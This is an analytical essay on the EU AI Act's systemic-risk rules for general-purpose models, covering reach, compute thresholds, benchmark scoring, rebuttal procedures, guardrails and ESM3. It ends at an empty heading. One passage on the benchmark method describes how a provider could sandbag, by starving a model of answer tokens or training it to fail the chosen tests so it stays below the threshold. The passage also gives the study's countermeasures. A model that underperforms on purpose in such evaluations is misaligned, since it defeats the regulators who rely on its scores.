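In Article 3(65), the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" concern the source of a risk, while "due to their reach" explains why the risk has a significant impact on the Union market. Wider use makes a model's faults more harmful without making the model more capable.

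Suppose one of the most advanced models has 1 million users and an older model has 1 billion. The older model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so the compute presumption does not apply to it. If each model makes one serious error a year for every 10,000 users, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, the advanced model makes 100 serious errors a year and the older one makes 100,000.

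The older model does a thousand times as much harm as the advanced one, yet its errors may not be a systemic risk. They don't qualify under the exclusive reading, because weaker models make them, or under the causal reading, because advanced capabilities don't produce them. They don't qualify under the risk-increase reading either, because the advanced model is no more dangerous than the older one. They qualify only under the presence reading, because the most advanced models can answer medical questions too.

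Now suppose the two models exchange users. The advanced model makes 100,000 serious errors and the older one 100. If R(F) and R(W) stand for total harm, the errors now count as specific to advanced capabilities under the risk-increase reading, although neither model's capabilities have changed. To avoid this result, a provider should compare the models at equal reach, for example by harm per user. It can then consider the number of users when judging whether the impact is significant.

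People may choose a model because it is the most capable. Its capabilities then help to cause the harm that comes from its wide use, so the risk could qualify under the causal reading. But a low price, a familiar brand or preinstallation on new phones also attracts users, and it would be hard to separate these causes. If popularity earned through quality were enough, nearly every fault in a popular leading model would meet the specificity requirement. The connection between capabilities and risk is closer when the capabilities change how people use the model, as when an employer lets a better model make more of its hiring decisions.

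Hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, are the nearest real case. Hacker and colleagues cite 2024 research that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. They also cite other studies that found that rates fall as models improve. At those two rates, the better model would still produce more false answers in total once people asked it about 38% more questions, so wider use can easily outweigh a lower rate.

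Hacker and colleagues see at best a "narrow road" to treating hallucinations as a systemic risk under the Act. Advanced models may word false claims more convincingly and add misleading sources, so that people act on them more often. That argument relies on a capability, persuasive writing, and would apply equally to a model with few users.

### Texts that give reach a larger role

Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, which may be a remnant of the November 2023 draft, but the recital also refers to users elsewhere. In the AI Act Service Desk's copy, the recital allows thresholds for high-impact capabilities to reflect "the number of users it may affect" and includes business and end users among the criteria for designation.

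Article 51(1)(b) matters more because it is binding. It lets the Commission designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". However, point (a) sets out only capabilities, so it provides no impact to compare a model's impact with. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its Guidelines fills this gap by comparing the model's impact with that of the most advanced models. This is sensible, though the FAQ does not explain how to measure the impact.

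Two of the criteria in Annex XIII concern users. Point (f), as quoted in the Joint Research Centre's study, is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach. The Commission must presume such an impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

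Reaching the figure of 10,000 creates a presumption of high market impact, not of systemic risk, and point (f) is only one of several criteria. In the November 2023 draft, the same figure was enough to put a model in the stricter category. The legislature therefore kept reach as a reason for designation but removed its automatic effect. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, although the Commission's guidance on AI agents suggests that a single factor can be decisive.

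In 2025, before the Code was final, the Commission gave reach an even larger role. Its question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or "other models that have an equivalent impact". It adds that models below the state of the art may pose such risks through their reach. The page cites Article 3(65) for this, but the idea of equivalent impact comes from Article 51, so the Commission read the classification rule into the definition of systemic risk.

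Its later FAQ is less clear. It says that models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks, but also that a provider may contest its model's classification by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and the systemic risks associated with them. If wide use could create systemic risk on its own, that argument would be incomplete for a model with a billion users.

### What would a provider have to assess after designation for reach?

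If the Commission designates the older model only because a billion people use it, Article 55 requires its provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The medical errors stem from the model's use, but this duty covers them only if they also meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

One answer is that the provider's duty to assess the errors ends once it finds that they are not specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider would still have to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but designation would not address the harm that prompted it.

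If risks from wide use do not qualify, the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) would have no effect. Courts usually avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of any effect, but that argument is weaker here because the provision could still apply to models with equivalent capabilities. The end of recital 111 supports a stronger objection. After designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess whether its model can still be considered to present systemic risks. If a model designated for its reach presents none by definition, the provider's request should succeed, and the designation would not last.

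Another answer is that designation treats the model *as if* it had high-impact capabilities. The word "equivalent" gives this some support, but when the legislature wanted to presume such capabilities, it did so expressly, in Article 51(2). Even if designation does work this way, the medical errors would still not qualify under the causal or risk-increase readings, because calling the older model's capabilities "high-impact" does not show that they cause the errors or that weaker models make fewer of them.

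The practical result would also be odd. If the provider had signed the Code, it would have to assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, even though an older model might be comparatively harmless in most of these areas. The bad medical advice that led to the model's designation could remain outside the assessment.

The remaining option is to read the definition more loosely, so that any risk from a general-purpose model qualifies if wide use gives it a significant impact. This reading matches the Commission's Q&A page, and it would give the provider of a model designated for its reach something useful to assess. But it would have to apply to every provider, because Article 3(65) gives systemic risk a single meaning. Providers of leading models would then also have to assess every common error with a large total effect, and the specificity requirement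 would exclude very little.

A narrower version of this answer fits the text better. It uses reach to compare the *size* of risks that already have the right source. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leading model enables 20 serious frauds a year per million users, because it can imitate people and run long conversations by itself. An older model enables only 2 per million. If the leading model has 10 million users and the older one has 100 million, each enables 200 frauds a year.

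The two models then have an equivalent impact. At equal reach, the leading model's fraud risk is ten times as high. Fraud risk is therefore specific to high-impact capabilities on the risk-increase reading, and also on the causal reading if those capabilities explain the difference. Because Article 3(65) refers to "models" in the plural, the Commission can first ask whether fraud is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and then whether the older model poses an equally large risk of the same kind. The older model's provider would have a real risk to assess, and the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) would have a purpose.

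One objection is that the older model's frauds come from its own, weaker capabilities. The objection succeeds on the exclusive reading, because fraud would not be specific to the most advanced models. On the other readings, this interpretation is probably the broadest the current text allows. The medical errors would still not qualify under the risk-increase or causal reading.

### How to count the users

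The Joint Research Centre's study proposes a way to measure a model's reach for classification. Each company that offers access to a model, whether or not it developed the model, would report monthly user numbers once it passed a threshold. It would count registered users, the internet addresses of unregistered ones, and customers who connect their own software to the model. The authority would add up the figures for each model across companies. The study suggests that reach should count only when a model has millions of users.

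The study rejects simpler methods. Downloads show how popular a model is, but not how many people use it or where they live. Surveys fail because most people do not know which version of a model they are using. The proposed count is also incomplete on its own, because one software customer may run an app with a million users, and the company behind the app would have to report too. The study leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

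The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the collection that includes this study to inform work under the AI Act, but the study does not represent the Commission's position. It also leaves the puzzle about Article 55 unsolved. It quotes Article 3(65) and concludes that using reach for classification is legally feasible, but does not discuss the words "specific to". It also concludes that most of the duties in the third draft of the Code could reduce the risks from wide use, since a provider can report on bias as well as on dangerous capabilities. The duties would therefore be useful if they applied to those risks, but whether they apply depends on the definition of systemic risk.

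### Four levels of systemic risk

A user count also misses models that a few people use to make decisions about many others. A police force of 5,000 officers might use a model whose output affects every resident of a large city. The Joint Research Centre's study leaves such uses aside. Hacker and colleagues include them in a framework that sorts systemic risks from AI into four levels by how the harm arises.

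At the first level, many organisations rely on the same model. If it is biased, the bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. This fits the wording in Article 3(65) about propagation across the value chain. But the specificity requirement can still exclude the risk, because an old or mediocre model can be as widely used as a leading one. Reach, in the ordinary sense of many users, matters most at this level.

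The second level involves several models that fail together. Banks might use models from different providers that were trained on similar data and all recommend selling the same shares during a crisis. None of the models needs to be unusually capable or widely used. Comparing R(F) with R(W) does not reveal this danger, because each figure describes only one model. Article 55 also places its duties on individual providers, who may know little about their competitors' models. Removing the specificity requirement from the definition would therefore solve only part of the problem.

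At the third level, a platform spreads a model's output or creates a feedback loop with it, as happened when Grok's images circulated on X. A recommendation system that favours posts that get reactions can show a misleading AI-generated post to millions of people. The model's capabilities may contribute, but the platform's design explains much of the harm.

The fourth level concerns models inside institutions such as courts, banks and police forces. Hacker and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, in which software uses past records to decide where to send officers. If the police used to patrol some districts more heavily, the records will contain more crimes from those districts, and the software may send even more officers there. The example shows how an unimpressive system can do lasting damage, but it is less useful as a criticism of Article 3(65), because software built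 only for this purpose is probably not a general-purpose model, in which case Chapter V would not cover it however systemic risk was defined.

A capability-based definition does not entirely exclude any of these levels. For instance, more capable AI agents might be trusted to trade on their own, which would connect the second level to advanced capabilities. But at each level, the definition misses cases where ordinary capabilities are enough and the harm comes from dependence, similarity, amplification or authority.

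### Models inside very large platforms

The Digital Services Act covers part of what the AI Act misses, especially at the third level. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if their technology is outdated.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and mitigating risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' well-being. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated this way. OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly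 users in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, roughly three and a half times the threshold for designation.

That figure covers only search, and many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation decision does not appear to separate the service's functions, and they leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because the Digital Services Act also covers risks from a service's "related systems". If they are right, the assessment could include biased salary advice. Otherwise, that advice might be covered only when ChatGPT searches the web for its answer.

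Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's designation will also let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to investigate systemic risks. This would help researchers detect the slow effects that the Joint Research Centre's study describes, which are hard to find without evidence from many conversations.

Recital 118 presumes that a platform's risk management fulfils the corresponding AI Act duties, but the presumption has a limited scope. The sentence that introduces it, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 118*, applies "to the extent that" models are embedded in designated platforms or search engines. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, and a risk assessment of ChatGPT would not obviously cover what those companies build. The presumption also does not clearly help a provider whose model runs on someone else's platform, because the platform's operator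 assesses the risks there.

The recital's exception for significant systemic risks outside the Digital Services Act probably includes loss of control over a model, which is not among the risks that platforms must assess. By contrast, Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act covers false statements that a model hallucinates about elections or individuals when they appear on a very large service, whereas the AI Act may not treat them as a systemic risk.

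The two laws also measure reach differently. Designation under the Digital Services Act applies to the service, so ChatGPT keeps its designation when OpenAI moves its users to a new model. Under the AI Act, the Commission would designate the model, which can lose most of its users on the day its provider replaces it. For harm that builds up over years of ordinary use, the service is usually the better unit for measuring reach, because people keep relying on it while the models behind it change.

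But a model can also reach very many people without any large service. If 10,000 companies in the EU each run a small app with 100,000 users on the older model from the first example, the model has its billion users, but no app comes near the 45 million at which the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply. The criterion of 10,000 business users in Annex XIII fits this case better because it counts the companies that can build on the model rather than the audience of any single product. The Commission could use that criterion to support designating the model, but on the risk-increase and causal readings, the provider would still not have to assess the medical errors.

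## How are high-impact capabilities identified?

A general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk mainly because it has high-impact capabilities, though a very large number of users can also lead to designation. Someone therefore has to establish whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Article 51 allows benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) to be used for this, but the only number it contains is for training compute. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

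### Why training compute?

For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption does not apply. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is enough for the presumption to apply.

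Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can work out the total computation used to train a model from the model's architecture or from the hardware it used. According to Recital 111, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, this total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

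*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny. It correlates with capabilities and risks, it is quantifiable, and outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training, when there is no model yet to run benchmarks on. The Guidelines make use of this by telling providers to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes that providers give notice when they commit their resources to that run.

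Few people claim that compute is more than a rough guide. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when explaining a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, which it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute "for now" because providers must track it anyway to work out their energy consumption. It also asks for an optional alternative based on capabilities.

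### Where compute and capability part

Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities because developers differ in how efficiently they use it. Better training data, for example, can make a model more capable without more compute. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and generally stronger. On that estimate, ranking the two by compute would put the weaker model first. The presumption still correctly covered both, since Epoch AI estimated that even GPT-5 used far more than 10^25 operations.

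The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but its estimated training compute is below the threshold, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply to it.

Kimi K2.5 could still be in the category. Article 51(1)(a) covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute went into it, and under the Guidelines the provider's duties begin as soon as the model meets that condition. But the European Commission also considers that, until it adopts further benchmarks, a provider has to notify it only if the model exceeds a compute threshold. A provider could therefore have all the duties in Article 55 without having to tell the Commission that its model exists.

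The text of the Act supports the opposite view. In the European Commission's *Article 52*, the duty to notify applies when a model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. The compute presumption is only one way to show that a model has them. A court could well hold that the provider of a model like Kimi K2.5 must notify if it knows that its model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission's view is easier to apply, because a provider can calculate its compute but has no official test for comparing its model with the most advanced models.

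### How to build a score from benchmarks

The Commission can supplement the compute figure with benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The most detailed proposal for a test is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre.

The regulator begins by choosing benchmarks. They should be widely accepted, publicly available and as diverse as possible, and they should measure general abilities. A test is too easy if the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. It is too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six:

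- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions from many subjects;
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a mathematics test;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks; and
- subsets of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, in which a model works as an agent on software and machine learning.

Next, the regulator runs many models, both weak and strong, on these tests and puts the scores in a table. The regulator then has to reduce the table to a single measure of capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal components analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A simple average would give some tests more influence merely because their scores are more spread out.

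A hypothetical table of three models and three tests shows how this works. Virology is not one of the six proposed benchmarks, but it will be useful below.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Virology | Common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 60% | −1.73 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 60% | 1.73 |

The calculation first puts the tests on the same scale. It subtracts each column's average from the scores in that column, then divides the results by the column's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The knowledge and mathematics scores both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The virology scores become 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71.

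After this step, the knowledge and mathematics columns are identical, and virology scores have no correlation with either. The combination that separates the models most therefore gives knowledge and mathematics a weight of 0.71 each and virology a weight of zero. Model C's common score is 0.71 × 1.22 + 0.71 × 1.22, or 1.73 before rounding. The common score accounts for two thirds of the total variation in the table, and virology accounts for the remaining third.

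Finally, the regulator picks a reference model that it considers just advanced enough, and every model with at least the same common score has high-impact capabilities. If B is the reference model, B and C qualify.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The same would apply to a model that does poorly on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, for which they give illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%. Only the remaining models would take the expensive agent tests.

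### What happened with 33 real models

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models using only the first four benchmarks, which include no agent tests. The common score captured 69% of the variation. The four benchmarks received nearly equal weights, between 23% and 26%, so a plain average would have produced almost the same ranking.

Hobbhahn and colleagues took GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as the reference model. Nine of the 33 models scored at least that high, led by OpenAI's o3-mini at 3.11. They called the choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and wrote that by July 2025 a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o1, would be more realistic. Their table has no score for the full o1, but if its preview version is the reference model, only two of the 33 qualify. The statistics can be used to rank models, but not to determine how far down the ranking "the most advanced" extends. Hobbhahn and colleagues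 leave that decision to the enforcement authority, to be made on legal, policy and risk grounds.

The ranking was stable. Judging by the reported correlations, about 96% of all pairs of models stayed in the same order when one of the four benchmarks was left out, and about 90% or more did when only two were used.

Even when the ranking of models is stable, classifications near the threshold can be unreliable. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. With the published weights, about three more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. One robustness test added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result. Errors of that size would lift Mistral Large over the threshold roughly one time in three. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider such errors large, so the real chance is probably smaller, but a provider whose duties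 depend on the result would have good reason to ask for a second measurement.

Mistakes in running the tests can distort the scores much more. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scores 73% in mathematics in the table, against 48% for GPT-4o, which can hardly be right. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results statistically and warn that the trial has many known failures. The trial was meant to show that the method is possible, and a regulator could not use its scores as they are.

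The DeepSeek case also shows that a provider could cheat by giving its model too little room to answer, or by training it to fail the chosen tests, so that its score stays below the threshold. The study proposes exact instructions for running each benchmark, a ban on training with the test questions, and a rule that the authority's result takes precedence if the authority gets substantially better performance with the same methods. It also counts on providers being reluctant to hide a model's abilities, because doing so makes the model look worse to customers. That deterrent is weak if the provider can publish good results on other tests.

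### Can one score reveal a dangerous skill?

In the invented table, model A is as good at virology as model C, the best of the three, but it fails the test because virology has no weight in the common score. Real skills are rarely so independent. A model that reasons well about science in general will usually be better at virology too. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research in which models kept roughly the same ranking from one benchmark to another.

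But developers can easily produce exceptions. They can train an average model on a lot of specialised biology, or remove hazardous biology from the training data of an excellent one. Either change would barely affect the common score. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities, and that the method is only as general as the tests it includes.

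The two possible errors have very different consequences. If a leading model happens to be poor at virology, it still enters the category, and its provider wastes some money assessing a biological risk that turns out to be low. If an average model is excellent at virology, its score keeps it out of the category, and its provider never has to assess the risk. Testing in stages makes the second error more likely, since poor results on general knowledge or mathematics would end the testing before it reached biology.

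A general score is therefore a reasonable way to decide which providers must assess risks, but it is poor evidence of which risks are specific to high-impact capabilities. To identify those risks, a provider needs tests of particular skills, such as AISI's simulated network attack. Under Recital 111, the thresholds should predict "associated systemic risk" as well as generality, which is a reason to add a few tests of dangerous skills to the six general ones.

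### How a provider can contest the presumption

The most obvious argument for a provider contesting its classification under Article 52 is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Paragraph 34 of the Guidelines describes this argument. The European Commission reasons that systemic risks are specific to those capabilities, so a model without them presents no systemic risk.

Hacker and colleagues cite paragraphs 34 and 35 as proof that generic abilities, such as producing text, are not high-impact capabilities. Neither paragraph mentions generic abilities, but the point follows indirectly. If producing text were enough, no provider of a language model could ever show that its model lacked high-impact capabilities, and the procedure would be useless. Hacker and colleagues go too far when they add that the capabilities must be "specific or unique to the most advanced models", because paragraph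 34 repeats the Act's words "match or exceed", and a capability that another model can match is not unique. The two paragraphs count against the presence reading of "specific to" but do not help to choose between the others.

The provider has to supply the evidence, which under paragraph 35 should include its benchmark results or, if training is not finished, the results it expects. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that may affect the model's capabilities, including the number of parameters, the selection of training data, the training techniques, the tools the model will use and how much text it can process at once.

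To rebut the presumption, a provider needs arguments "manifestly calling into question" it, so a few disappointing test results are unlikely to be enough. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations therefore has a better chance than one whose model used 3 × 10^26 and got the same benchmark results. This is sensible as long as compute tracks capability, but the weakness of compute as a measure then affects both whether the presumption arises and whether the provider can rebut it.

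A bigger difficulty for the provider is that it does not know which models its own must fall short of, because the Commission has not named a reference model in the Guidelines. The safest evidence would be that its model scores far below several acknowledged leading models on tests that measure different capabilities, run under conditions the Commission can repeat.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments against the classification, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The final decision must state reasons. Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties on systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

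### Can guardrails take a model out of the category?

A provider can also admit that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The European Commission accepts in principle that such models may exist. However, it says in paragraph 40 that safeguards, whether in place or planned, are not a suitable ground for removing a model from the systemic-risk category. The model still poses the risks, and the safeguards are part of what Article 55 requires.

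Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, would leave a leading model with near-perfect guardrails outside the category. They and the Commission both think that a model can be highly capable without presenting systemic risk, but they disagree on whether guardrails can be the reason and on what happens when the evidence is unclear.

The Act's definition of risk supports Hacker and colleagues' position, because near-perfect guardrails would make harm very unlikely. Article 52(2) also supports it, because it lets a provider rely on a model's "specific characteristics". A trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is arguably one of these, though a filter that the provider runs on its own servers is not.

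The timing of the procedure supports the Commission's approach in paragraph 40, which avoids making the law depend on a provider's promises about its guardrails. A provider has to notify as soon as it knows that its model will cross the threshold. This may be months before the model is finished, when the guardrails are usually only planned. A provider that had left the category would later have no Article 55 duty to check whether its guardrails still worked.

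The text also favours the Commission when evidence is lacking. Hacker and colleagues treat systemic risk as something that must be present before a model enters the category. But under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects the provider's arguments if the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risks. A model therefore stays in the category if nobody can tell whether its guardrails are good enough.

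The line between a safeguard and a missing capability is less clear than paragraph 40 suggests. Suppose one provider trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens, and another removes the relevant papers from the training data so its model never learns the answers. The refusals are a mitigation. Removing the papers looks like one too, but paragraph 35 lists data selection among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, so it may count as evidence that the model lacks the capability. That distinction makes sense, because knowledge a model never acquired is harder to bring out than knowledge it was trained to withhold. But removing the papers would rarely take the second provider's model out of the category, because the model could still match the leading models in programming and pose a cyber risk.

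### Is it enough to lead in one field?

If a model can have a dangerous skill without strong general ability, it matters whether a model that leads in only one field has high-impact capabilities. The most discussed candidate is ESM3, which predicts and designs the sequence, structure and function of proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* estimates that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation. The researchers based this estimate on the model's documentation and did no experiments to confirm it.

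Despite its title, the paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act, so ESM3 would have to qualify as one before its capabilities were compared with those of the leading models. The Guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. They also exclude models built specifically for narrow tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather.

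The paper argues that ESM3 easily meets the compute part of this test because even the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. That figure is almost certainly wrong for the smallest version and probably belongs to the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. With the 771 billion training tokens that the paper reports, the usual estimate for the smallest version is about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, and it would have had to go through the data about 15 times to reach even 10^23. This matters because the smallest version is the one anybody can download, and it seems not to meet either part of the Commission's test.

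However, the test is only indicative. Under paragraph 20 of the Guidelines, a model that fails it can still count as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. One could argue that ESM3 qualifies because designing proteins, predicting their structure and explaining their function are distinct tasks, and because recital 98 associates generality with a billion parameters and large-scale training. This argument is reasonable but not strong, since all these tasks concern proteins, and the recitals' typical example is a model that generates text, audio, images or video.

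If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, it would still have to match the most advanced general-purpose models to have high-impact capabilities. It is presumably better than most chatbots at designing proteins but cannot hold a conversation, and Article 3(64) does not specify whether to compare models skill by skill or as a whole.

If matching the leading models at any one skill were enough, too many models would qualify. A modest general-purpose model might be the best in the world at translating Estonian contracts, but that is not a good reason to put it in the strictest category. Article 3(64) does not mention danger, so it does not support counting only skills that create serious danger. For the automatic route in Article 51(1)(a), it is therefore better to require that a model match the leading models overall, which is also what the Joint Research Centre's method and the compute presumption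 measure.

Designation leaves more room for specialised models. Several criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, concern general strength: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, and the model's ability to learn new tasks, act autonomously and use tools. But point (d) refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality" (a form of data such as text, images or sound) and to specific types of input and output, with biological sequences as its example. Setting thresholds for each modality would be pointless if a model had to match the leading models in all of them.

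*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* takes the mention of biological sequences as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. That is plausible, but the example doesn't show that they meant to cover models that handle only such sequences. It would make equal sense if they were thinking of a chatbot that can also read and write DNA. Such a model would pass the Commission's language test, and the Commission could designate it for its biological skill even if it was mediocre at mathematics. The skill would then be equivalent to a high-impact capability, so the biological risk could meet the specificity requirement on most readings.

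For ESM3, the paper recommends that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly, designate the model and revise the Guidelines. It also suggests amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would be more reliable, but lawmakers would also have to change Article 3(65). That article defines systemic risk by the high-impact capabilities "of general-purpose AI models", so the provider of a designated protein model could otherwise argue that the model's risks come from capabilities of another kind.

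## What happens when the most advanced models change?

Different models will soon be at the top of the results of whatever tests the Commission adopts. Article 3(64) compares each model with "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" but doesn't specify the date of the comparison or how close a model must come to "match" them. It is also unclear whether the most advanced models include those that a company has built but not released.

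A model may drop out of the strictest category because newer models have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous and as popular as before. A risk may also stop counting as systemic, even for the newest models, because weaker models now pose it too.

### The date of the comparison

The Act's text suggests that the standard for high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models change. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", and Recital 111 calls the compute figure an "initial threshold". In paragraph 38 of its Guidelines, the Commission also rejects a fixed level of capabilities and expects the required level to change. If the comparison were fixed at the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, a model that matched the most advanced models of that date would have high-impact capabilities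 even after such models had become ordinary.

On its 2025 question-and-answer page, the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", and adds that the models in this category may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. This sounds like a continuous comparison, under which a model could have high-impact capabilities in March and lack them in December. But the statement would also be true if the Commission compared each model only once, because each new model is compared with stronger models than the last one was.

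The Guidelines favour a single comparison. When a provider contests the compute presumption, the European Commission asks whether its model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". That date can fall months before release. Suppose the best model scores 158 on some index on that date, and the provider expects its own model to score 160 at release six months later. If the top score rises by 7.5 points in the meantime, the provider's model will be released 5.5 points behind the leader.

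The European Commission has some room to correct such forecasts. According to the AI Act Service Desk's FAQ, it may consider information a provider submits after notifying, and the Commission's decision may set conditions for a later reassessment.

The Act also doesn't specify what happens if the provider of the best model withdraws it. The word "recorded" in Article 3(64) suggests that the threshold stays at that model's level. The European Commission seems to agree, since its page refers to the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models "so far".

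### How close is a match?

Taken literally, "match or exceed" would cover only models at least as good as the best one, so the category would usually have a single member. The plural "models" in Article 3(64) suggests a larger group, and measurement errors make exact equality meaningless. Some tolerance is therefore necessary, but neither the Act nor the Guidelines specifies how much.

The tolerance has to be measured from the leading model's score. In paragraph 38, the European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being among the most advanced models, so a model that matches the most advanced models becomes one of them. If the leader scores 167 and the tolerance is 5 points, a model scoring 162 joins the group. If matching any member were enough, a model scoring 157 could then join by matching that one, then a model scoring 152, and so on until almost every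 model qualified.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, can show how quickly a leading model falls behind. The Act does not mention the index, so it is not the legal test, and a general score can miss a dangerous skill. The top score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. The table assumes the top score keeps rising steadily at that rate and follows a model that led with 150 points.

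| Months since it led | Top score | Gap | With a 5-point tolerance | With a 10-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | In the set | In the set |
| 4 | 155 | 5 | At the limit | In the set |
| 8 | 160 | 10 | Out | At the limit |
| 13 | 166 | 16 | Out | Out |

A former leader thus stays in the set for about four months with a 5-point tolerance and about eight with a 10-point tolerance. Real progress comes in jumps, so the period could be much shorter. If a competitor released a model 6 points better the following week, the former leader would fall outside the 5-point tolerance.

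The tolerance also determines how the law treats open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which corresponds to 5 points at this pace. That gap would put them at the edge of the narrower set and well inside the wider one.

A wide tolerance also affects the specificity requirement, because a model inside the set no longer counts as a weaker model. With a 10-point tolerance, even the best weaker model is about eight months behind the leader, so the gap between their risks will tend to be larger. A loose definition of "match" therefore covers more providers and, on the risk-increase reading, can also give each of them more risks to assess.

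A model can legally count as one of the most advanced for longer than its product names suggest. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. If the newest version is still comparable to the most advanced models, the whole model plausibly stays in that group, including older versions still on sale.

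The same rule can postpone a provider's duties for a leading model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission accepts that this transition period may cover a new version of such a model released now.

### Do unreleased models count?

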